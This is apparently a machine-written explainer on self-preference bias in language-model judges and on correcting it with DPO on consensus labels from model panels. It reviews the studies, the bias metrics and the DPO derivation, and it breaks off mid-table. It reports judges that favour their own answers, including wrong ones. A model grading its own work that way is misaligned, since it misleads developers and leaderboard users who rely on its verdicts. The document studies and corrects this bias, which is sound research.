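# Direct Preference Optimization on consensus gold labels as a correction for self-preference in language-model judges

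## Language models as judges and their preference for their own answers

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and developers also use them as judges to grade the answers of other models. Some judges pick their own answers more often than the quality of those answers warrants, which researchers call self-preference. One proposed correction trains the judge further with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), using the majority choice of several uninvolved models as the right answer.

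Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted an alternative to human graders, who are slow and expensive, for tasks such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, which have no answer key that a program could check. A judge can pick the better of two answers, mark a single answer, or mark an answer with a reference solution at hand. Comparing answers reveals small differences that separate marks miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

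That figure overstates how well the graders agree, because two graders who guess will also agree fairly often. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built. Correcting for chance agreement lowered every judge's score by 34 to 41 points. The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 85% raw agreement to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

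### Reading a verdict

Research on self-preference mostly uses the pairwise format, in which the judge compares its own answer with one from another model. In an invented example, a newspaper reports that a small town will close its only bridge for eight months from March, and that shopkeepers on the far bank expect to lose trade. One model writes a vague summary: "The council has approved major repairs to an ageing bridge, prompting concern among residents." Another writes a factual one: "The town's only bridge will close for eight months from March, and shopkeepers fear for their trade." The judge receives the article, the vague summary under the heading "Summary1", the factual one under "Summary2", and a request to reply with only "1" or "2". *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) presents its comparisons to the judge in this form.

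The reply is the judge's verdict, and it is a single token, the unit of text (a word or a piece of one) that a model produces at each step. Before a token appears, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter with access to those numbers can therefore see how close the decision was. Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over everything else. The usual step is to ignore the remainder and rescale:

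score for Summary1 = p("1") / (p("1") + p("2")) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) use this formula with the letters A and B in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They have the judge write an explanation and then a letter in double square brackets, so they take the two letters' probabilities just after the opening brackets. The score therefore also depends on the explanation, which is already part of the text the judge is continuing.

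### Position bias

Many judges rate the same texts differently depending on their order in the prompt, which is called position bias. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in three quarters of the cases. This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. But Panickssery and colleagues compared summaries from different models, and GPT-4 still reversed its verdict with the order 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58%, and Meta's Llama 2 89%.

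Newer judges generally have less position bias, but they vary widely. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from one half, and found a difference of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict, yet it had the worst position bias of the 21 judges.

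A good result on one task also does not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 did respectably in that test, at 0.041. On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Haiku chose the second-placed answer both times in 794 of these, and the first-placed answer both times in only one. Differences in prompt and material probably account for much of the gap. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as is normal when two competent models summarise the same article.

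So experimenters show the judge every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. In the bridge example, suppose the factual summary now comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.36 and "2" a probability of 0.54. The vague summary scores 0.54 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.60. The judge leans towards whichever summary comes first, but it favours the vague one in both orders, with an average score of 0.70.

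Panickssery and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues average the judge's results over the two answer orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and treat anything else as a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, allow ties as verdicts and keep a clear verdict if the other order produced a tie. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, discard every pair on which the order changes the verdict. Under averaging, a judge that always replies "1" scores exactly 0.5 on everything and looks perfectly fair. Discarding pairs avoids that, but the discarded pairs are likely to be the close ones, where bias can most easily change the verdict.

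### Where the verdicts go

Model judges are most visible in public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which rank models by a judge's verdicts. Chatbot Arena, which Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside MT-Bench, instead collects votes from human users. A judge that favours its own writing raises its own rank on the leaderboard, and may also raise the ranks of models that write like it.

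Companies also use judges for quality control. Norman and colleagues point to hundreds of documented deployments in working products. Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess whether Bing search results are relevant, according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025).

The third use is training. Developers collect a judge's verdicts on pairs of answers and train another model, or the same one, to produce more of what the judge preferred. The judge's errors then become part of the next model instead of just misleading people who read a leaderboard. Dietz and colleagues measured what can happen when one judge both shapes a system and scores it. They used a model judge to reorder the results of search systems, then scored the reordered lists with the same judge. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by human relevance labels.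 The reordering did improve the systems, so the judge was useful as a component, but its scores were useless for measuring how good the results were.

### The first reports of self-preference

If the judge in the bridge example wrote the vague summary itself, its score of 0.70 for that weaker text begins to look like self-preference. A single case can't show that, though, because the judge may favor that style regardless of who wrote it.

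Zheng and colleagues found an early hint that language-model judges prefer their own answers. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the judges were biased towards their own answers.

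In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers, without being told who had written them. It was asked in one prompt which summary was better, and in another which one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When judging quality, where 0.5 would mean no preference, it gave its own summaries an average score of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5's averages were 0.58 and 0.43. Llama 2's were near 0.5 on both, but it reversed its judgements 89% of the time, which would put its averages there whatever its preferences. Recognition here means only that a model can distinguish its own texts from others, without assuming that it has any notion of itself.

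To test whether the recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to identify its own XSUM summaries. Its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90, though no training example had asked about quality. Across many such runs, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear.

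This is suggestive but has a weakness. As a control, they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries. Recognition fell to 0.17 and self-preference to 0.19, which is on the same line relating the two as before. They took this as a sign that the link is robust, but it could equally mean that a model trained on one question about two summaries then answers every such question the same way, whether the prompt asks about length, authorship or quality. That possibility matters for any correction that trains a judge on replies of "1" and "2".

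Wataoka and colleagues proposed familiarity as another cause. In most of the open models they examined, a judge gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to it, and the effect was about the same whether the judge or another model had written the text. A model's own writing is predictable to it, so it would favor that writing even without recognizing it as its own.

More recent work has found much less self-preference than the early studies did. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally poor answer from a different model. Judges often voted for the replacement too. Uncertainty about hard cases, regardless of authorship, accounted for about 90% of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs. In the paper's rerun of the 2024 summary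 tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own weaker summaries than for other models' weaker summaries.

Yet some models still show self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of roughly equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. Labels saying who produced an answer can also create a bias that is absent in blind judging. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score sets of story ingredients that models had selected from a fixed list. Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference after adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness.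 Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of "another language model" changed its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had selected it.

Some of a judge's remaining preference for its own answers is also deserved, since a strong model often does write the better answer. Distinguishing deserved preference from bias requires a standard independent of the judge.

### Training a judge on other models' verdicts

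A gold label is the answer that experimenters treat as correct when they score or train a model, such as the right number for a sum. Because there is no such answer for a choice between two summaries, and human opinions cost money, Barzdukas and colleagues asked several models from other families, none of which had written either summary, to choose between them. These models form a gold panel, and the majority's choice is the gold consensus label. Dietz and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for search evaluation, a majority vote that excludes any model related to the system under test.

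Gold labels can also be used to train the judge. DPO learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. If the gold panel prefers the factual summary of the bridge story, the prompt contains the article, both summaries and the request for a number, the chosen output is "2" and the rejected output is "1". Because both summaries are in the prompt, DPO trains the judge to rank the two verdicts rather than to write better summaries. It does this by raising the probability of the chosen verdict relative to the rejected one. Using a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to the model, reduces the resources needed for training because the original weights stay fixed.

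If the consensus of other models supplies the right verdicts, training a judge on it could correct the judge's self-preference, because the training data include the cases in which the judge chose its own answer and the panel chose the rival's. But a preference pair doesn't include the reason for its verdict. From the bridge pair, a judge might learn to look for dates and consequences, to copy the panel's preferences in summaries, or to mark down anything that reads like its own writing. In the last case, it would start rejecting its own good summaries along with the bad.

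## When favouring one's own answer is a bias

A judge that compares its own answer with a rival's can pick either one, and the gold label can favour either one. That makes four possible outcomes:

| | Gold label favours the judge's answer | Gold label favours the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge picks its own answer** | Legitimate self-preference | Illegitimate self-preference |
| **Judge picks the rival's answer** | Undeserved self-rejection | Unbiased agreement |

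In the bridge example, suppose the judge wrote the vague summary and picked it, while the gold panel preferred the rival's factual one. That verdict is illegitimate self-preference. Barzdukas and colleagues use three of the four outcomes and leave out undeserved self-rejection, where the judge rejects its own answer even though the panel thought it was better. A correction that taught a judge to distrust its own writing would produce more of these verdicts, and an experiment that doesn't count them would miss the damage.

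"Illegitimate" describes a verdict's outcome, not its cause. A judge that chose by coin toss would pick its own answer in half of the cases where the rival's was better.

The rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Chen, Wei and colleagues ran 11 judges against the same seven rivals on maths, factual and programming questions, where an answer key or a test program shows which answers are correct. They kept only the questions that either the judge or its rival, but not both, had answered correctly. On the maths set, MATH500, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model was seldom wrong. If a judge is right on 96 questions out of 100, it might pick itself on all of those and on three of the other four. Then 97% of its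 votes for itself are legitimate, but it has also voted for itself in 75% of the cases where it should not have. Across the 11 judges, the models that were better at maths and factual questions were also more likely to pick their own answers when those were wrong.

### What a bias score adds up

Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the rate at which a judge favours its own answers minus its accuracy, meaning the share of items on which its answer really was the better one. The illegitimate rate is how often the judge favours its own answer among the items it lost. The legitimate rate is how often it does so among the items it won. So

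rate of favouring itself = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate

and subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first product unearned credit and the second unrecognised merit. Suppose a judge compares 100 of its summaries with a rival's, and the gold panel prefers the judge's in 40 cases. The judge picks its own summary in 30 of those 40 and in 24 of the other 60. Its legitimate rate is 0.75 and its illegitimate rate is 0.40, so

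bias = 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14

This matches the direct count, since the judge favoured itself 54 times and deserved to 40 times.

Now suppose that, after training, the judge picks its own summary in only 16 of the 40 cases where its summary was better, and still in 24 of the other 60. The bias is now 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, which would count as a perfect correction. But the judge favours as many of its worse summaries as before, and it gets 48 verdicts wrong instead of 34.

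Guessing also distorts the score. A judge that picks at random has a rate of 0.5 in both groups, so its bias is 0.5 minus its accuracy. If its own answers are nearly always the worse ones, with an accuracy of 0.05 for example, its bias score is 0.45 even though it has no preference for itself.

Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on the illegitimate rate because unearned credit depends on it. They measure this rate as an average probability, not a count of verdicts. A judge that always gives its own losing answer a probability of 0.4 has an illegitimate rate of 40%, even though it would pick the rival's answer every time.

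### Subtracting the gold verdicts

The most direct way to isolate bias is to subtract what the gold panel thinks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the result the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. They assume that a verdict depends on the quality gap between the two answers, δ, plus the judge's bias towards its own answer, b:

judge's probability of picking its own answer = σ(δ + b)

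gold probability of picking that answer = σ(δ)

DBG score = the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 0.5, 3 into 0.95 and −3 into 0.05. Because the curve flattens at both ends, the same bias has a smaller effect when one answer is clearly better. With b = 0.5, two equally good answers give a DBG score of about 12 points (0.62 − 0.50), but a gap of δ = 3 gives about 2 points (0.97 − 0.95). This makes scores from different pairings hard to compare.

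Chen, Wang and colleagues took 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (everyday requests to a chatbot), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and a set of German–English translations. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 formed the gold panel. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. For the same pairs, the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5% and Llama gave them 50.0%. Qwen therefore underrated its own answers relative to the panel, although comparing its judgments only with Llama's would suggest a slight bias in its own favour.

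Since these are win rates, a judge that always gives its own answer a probability of 0.51 scores 100%. Chen, Wang and colleagues accept this as an approximation that works well when the probabilities are far from 0.5.

They found that, against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1. They concluded that larger judges are less biased and recommended using them.

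The formula has terms only for quality and bias, so poor judging can be counted as bias. Suppose the panel prefers a weak model's answers 5% of the time. If the model cannot tell good answers from bad and guesses, it picks its own 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 45 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored close to that, so its score may reflect guessing rather than bias.

### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to use only pairs of equally good answers, so the judge has no reason to choose one for its quality. Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in quarter-point steps. Two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25. For example, when the prompt asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer scored 9.25 and Kimi K2 Thinking's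 scored 9.375. Both suggested tying a bag of vinegar over the showerhead.

Each judge saw every such pair in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted a vote for itself only if it picked its own answer both times. To measure how often a judge would pick any given answer in both orders, they showed it pairs of answers from two other models, equal in quality to each other and to the judge's own, and designated one of the two as the target. A judge with no preference would pick the target in both orders for about half the pairs if its choices stayed the same when the order was swapped, and for fewer if they sometimes changed.

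bias = share of firm votes for its own answer − share of firm votes for the target

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. The corresponding rates were 19.3% and 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a bias of −0.229, and 2.0% and 8.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a bias of −0.060. Llama's low baseline suggests that its verdicts mostly changed with the order of the answers.

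A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones can also have a bias score near zero. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each model 100 easy pairs, with a gap of at least 2.5 points, and required it to get 80% right. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, the closest to neutral of all 20 models, but got only 51% of the easy pairs right. Llama 3.1 8B narrowly failed with 77%. Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four marked them down by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

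The scoring is the weak point. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average over the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between answers that count as equal. Averaging their scores helps, but some error remains. When a strong and a weak model get the same score, the weak model's score is more likely to be too high and the strong model's too low, so the strong model's answer is probably still a little better. Some of the apparent bias in strong models may therefore be a justified preference for the better answer, and the baseline cannot remove it because its target is an arbitrary answer from some other model. This can't explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 went far in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate a preference for one's own answers from a preference for those of related models.

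Chae and colleagues had judges score selections from a fixed list, so style cannot explain their blind results. The small effect that remained in those results disfavoured the judge's own selections.

Equal-quality pairs are good for detecting self-preference but of little use for training it away. They have no correct verdict, so they belong in none of the four cells and cannot supply a chosen and a rejected verdict.

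### Swapping in another model's losing answer

A judge's self-preference is illegitimate only on items where its own answer is the worse of the two. These tend to be items the judge finds hard, and a model that fails to solve a maths problem is badly placed to tell which of two solutions is correct.

To allow for this, Roytburg and colleagues used a control they call the evaluator quality baseline. For each item on which the judge's answer had lost to the rival's, they looked for other models whose answers to the same prompt had also lost to that rival's answer. They replaced the judge's answer with one of these and asked the judge again. The excess is the probability the judge assigned to its own losing answer minus the probability it assigned to the replacement, averaged if there were several replacements. A judge with no preference for itself should have an excess of zero or less.

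In the bridge example, the judge gave its own vague summary an average score of 0.70 against the factual one. Suppose the panel also ranked another model's vague summary below the factual one, and the judge gave that summary 0.65. Then only 0.05 of the 0.70 comes from the judge being the author. The rest comes from a preference for vague summaries or a poor ability to recognise good ones.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 pairs in all. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

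| Task | Average probability given to its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 9.1 points |
| Translation | 42.4% | 3.1 points |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 29.6% | 1.0 points |
| MMLU (factual questions) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 33.5% | −7.6 points |

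On AlpacaEval, this judge gave its own losing answers a probability of 39%, compared with about 32% for other models' losing answers. Authorship made no detectable difference on MMLU.

Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, usually with a much smaller effect. The 10.4% is a share of the measured self-preference, not of the judges, and that total initially includes all the probability that even an impartial judge gives the worse answer when it is unsure.

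The baseline changes which models look worst. Roytburg and colleagues reused the AlpacaEval answers and gold labels of Chen, Wang and colleagues, so we can compare the Qwen2.5 judges across the two methods. Each judge's own answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B. The middle column below is derived from the other two.

| Judge | Own losing answers | Other models' losing answers | Excess |
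|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge, which has a DBG score of 41.7 points, chooses on average as if at random. The 14B model looked almost fair, with a score of 2.1 points, but it favours its own losing answers clearly more than those of other models. This excess also grows with model size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B. Larger judges are therefore still the better choice for accuracy, but they may favour themselves more when they are wrong.

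*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for judges that mark answers against a checklist. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers by the rate for other models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no difference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, meaning it wrongly passed its own answers less often than other models' answers.

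Roytburg and colleagues offer further evidence that uncertainty is at work by measuring the entropy of the verdicts, which is 1 when the judge is split evenly between two answers and 0 when it is certain. Judges that were unsure about pairs containing their own losing answer were about equally unsure about the replacements, with a correlation of 0.85. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favours. A probability of 0.8 for the judge's own answer has the same entropy as a probability of 0.2, so two equally confident verdicts could favour opposite answers.

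### Objections to the baseline

The comparison is valid only if the replacement is about as good as the answer it replaces. The matching guarantees only that both lost to the same rival, and one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. The problem is worst for strong judges, because a 32B model's losing answer is probably better than a 7B model's losing answer to the same prompt. Part of the excess in the lower rows of the Qwen table could therefore come from better answers rather than bias.

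Roytburg and colleagues reply that the matching tends to select replacements about as capable as the judge, because a very capable model seldom fails on the same items as a weak judge. They found a correlation of 0.85 between a judge's win rate and the average win rate of the models that replaced it. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own family made little difference. For the maths, factual and programming tasks, they also tried stricter matching, keeping only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge or, separately, only the two models closest to it in accuracy. They describe the results as consistent.

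The figures for individual judges are less reassuring. For four of the 11 judges, the excess changes sign depending on the rule, though mostly where it is small. When only the two closest models remain, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B falls from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, so it could well be zero. For Qwen2.5-72B it falls from 12.8 to 7.9. One would expect these falls if some of the excess came from mismatched quality. But requiring the same wrong answer raises the excess for Llama 3.3 70B from 4.4 points to 13.5. It seems safe to conclude that most measured self-preference is not about authorship, but how much is left for any particular strong judge is still quite uncertain.

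The large negative values are also hard to explain as guessing on hard items, which should give an excess near zero. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much less likely to vote for their own losing news summaries than for the replacements. Either these models are biased against their own summaries, or the replacements were better.

The other objection is that the gold labels may be wrong. For AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation, a panel of three models decides which answers lost. If the panel is wrong about an item, a judge that correctly prefers its own answer is counted as biased. Roytburg and colleagues reply that the panel's models are neither judges nor rivals in the test, so their labels at least contain no self-preference. They also report that the models' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.60 to 0.68. Models that agree can still share mistakes, and Roytburg and colleagues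 concede that the labels are not definitive and that future work should use human ones. The better defence is that the main result does not depend on the panel, because the average reduction was about 99% on maths, where a program checks the answers. That was larger than on any of the three tasks with model-made labels.

The measured bias also depends on which models are on the reference panel. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, OpenAI's 120B model had a ratio of 1.00 against the full set of reference models, and 1.26 when models from its own family were excluded. Including models from the judge's family on the panel can therefore hide self-preference.

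### Hard items in the training data

For many judges, most of the items on which the judge picked its own answer and the gold panel picked the rival's are probably just hard, yet these are the natural items to collect for training self-preference out of a judge. Barzdukas and colleagues tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. On AlpacaEval, that model would have given another model's losing answers about five sixths of the probability it gave its own, and on MMLU nearly all of it. Barzdukas and colleagues used news summarisation, so the proportion in their data may differ. Roytburg and colleagues, who include several of the same people, warn that current interventions may be aimed at noise.

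The rate at which judges pick their own wrong answers can mislead without a baseline. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges were less likely to pick their own wrong answers when asked to reason first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline. On MATH500, reasoning slightly lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its own losing answers, from 49.7% to 46.6%, but the excess over the baseline doubled from 9.4 points to 18.9. The figures without reasoning rest on only 29 items, and the same judge's excess disappeared on MMLU, so reasoning may help in some places.

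Training on hard items is useful because a judge that learns to get them right is a better judge, and it will also pick its own bad answers less often. But that drop alone would not show that its self-preference had changed. Testing for a change would require giving the trained judge the replacement pairs too. If it now also chooses other models' losing answers less often, it has become better at hard items, or at least better at predicting the panel. If the drop is limited to its own losing answers, the training has changed how it responds to authorship.

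## How DPO with a low-rank adapter changes a verdict

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* to make models write better text, such as summaries and chat replies. In a judge's preference pair, each output is a single token, "1" or "2". The same loss applies, but it behaves differently with such short outputs, and some of DPO's known weaknesses nearly disappear.

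### From preferences to a loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a model on preferences in two stages, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a separate reward model to score outputs as human raters would, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce outputs with high scores. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss (the number that training tries to reduce) can replace both stages.

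The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

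RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

objective = average of r(y) − β × average of log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

Here p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model, and both averages are over the outputs y that p produces. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The objective penalizes this divergence because a reward learned from a limited set of comparisons is only reliable for outputs like the ones the raters saw. Beta sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

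The best possible model under this objective multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β × log Z

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. The objective is largest when p equals p*, so p* is the best model.

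Z is a nuisance, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both outputs in a pair and cancels in the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in place of p*, and look for the model that makes the recorded preferences most probable. That gives the DPO loss:

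loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ] )

The expression in square brackets measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen output than that of the rejected one. It does not use a reward model.

With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written references in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of cases.

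### The loss for a single token

For a judge, the chosen output is the gold verdict and the rejected output is the other number. Let L be the log-odds of the gold verdict, in natural logarithms:

L = log( p(gold verdict) / p(other verdict) )

L is positive when the judge leans towards the gold verdict and negative when it leans towards the wrong one. Regrouping the four probabilities in the DPO loss gives

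loss = −log σ( β × (L − L_ref) )

This is the ordinary logistic regression loss, applied to the change in log-odds since training began. In the bridge example, the judge gave a probability of 0.72 to "1", its own vague summary, and 0.18 to "2", which the panel preferred. So L_ref is log(0.18 / 0.72) = −1.39. The loss falls as soon as L rises above −1.39, but the verdict changes only when L passes zero.

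A language model gives every token a raw score, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The rescaling cancels in L, so L is the gold verdict's logit minus the other verdict's logit. DPO's gradient therefore pushes the gold verdict's logit up and the other verdict's logit down equally, and is zero for every other token's logit.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that, on longer outputs, DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected text, since the loss only requires the rejected one to fall faster. When each verdict is a single token, raising the gold logit and lowering the other always makes the gold verdict more probable. But the logits share weights, so an update could still lower both as a side effect, and the judge might begin to reply with something other than a number. The loss would not penalize this, but experimenters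 can check for it by tracking p("1") + p("2"), which is 0.90 in the example.

This simplification doesn't apply to a judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because its outputs are long texts. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B judge in three stages, the second of which was DPO on chosen and rejected judgements. Leaving out the DPO stage lowered agreement with the human labels of the PandaLM test set from 76.8% to 75.7%. On their own benchmark, whose labels come from existing evaluation records rather than new human annotation, agreement fell from 71.5% to 68.2%. DPO seems to help such a judge modestly, and the larger gain is probably less informative because that benchmark came from the same pipeline as the training data.

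### Equal weights at the start

Training changes the model in small steps, and each pair pushes on its own log-odds with a force equal to the slope of its loss:

push = β × σ( −β × (L − L_ref) )

The σ term is the pair's weight. At the first step, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so L − L_ref is zero and every pair has a weight of σ(0) = 0.5. A pair on which the judge gave the gold verdict with 99% confidence therefore gets the same weight as one on which it gave the wrong verdict with 99% confidence.

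This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' explanation that DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. They mean ranking by the implicit reward, β × log(p / p_ref), which measures departure from the reference model. Before training, that reward is zero for every output, so a pair gains extra weight only if training moves it in the wrong direction.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, instead trains the judge to output the gold verdict by minimising −log p(gold verdict). If we ignore all tokens except the two verdicts, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has magnitude 1 − p(gold verdict). A pair therefore has a weight of 0.01 if the judge gives the gold verdict a probability of 99%, and a weight of 0.99 if it gives a probability of 1%.

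The difference matters when the judge already gets most of the training pairs right. Suppose it gives the gold verdict a probability of 0.95 on 90 pairs and 0.10 on another 10. Under cross-entropy, the 10 wrong pairs supply two thirds of the total push (9.0 of 13.5). Under DPO they supply a tenth, and the rest makes the judge surer of verdicts it already gives. Correcting particular verdicts with DPO therefore requires data that contain plenty of them.

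Equal weighting helps when labels are unreliable. If the panel is wrong about an item and the judge is confidently right, cross-entropy gives the wrong label almost the maximum weight, while DPO gives it the same weight as any other.

### The loss at which a verdict flips

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the DPO loss must go before a wrong ranking becomes right. Let c be the log-odds by which the reference model favours the rejected output, so c = −L_ref. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

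loss ≤ −log σ(β × c)

The ranking flips when L reaches zero. At that point, L − L_ref equals c, and substituting c into the loss gives the threshold.

Every pair starts with a loss of −log σ(0) = 0.693. The table below gives the thresholds for a beta of 0.1, a common setting. The last row is an invented pair of long texts.

| Reference model's position | Change in log-odds needed | Loss at the flip | Weight at the flip |
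|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure of the wrong verdict (the bridge pair) | 1.39 | 0.626 | 0.47 |
| 90% sure | 2.20 | 0.589 | 0.45 |
| 99% sure | 4.60 | 0.490 | 0.39 |
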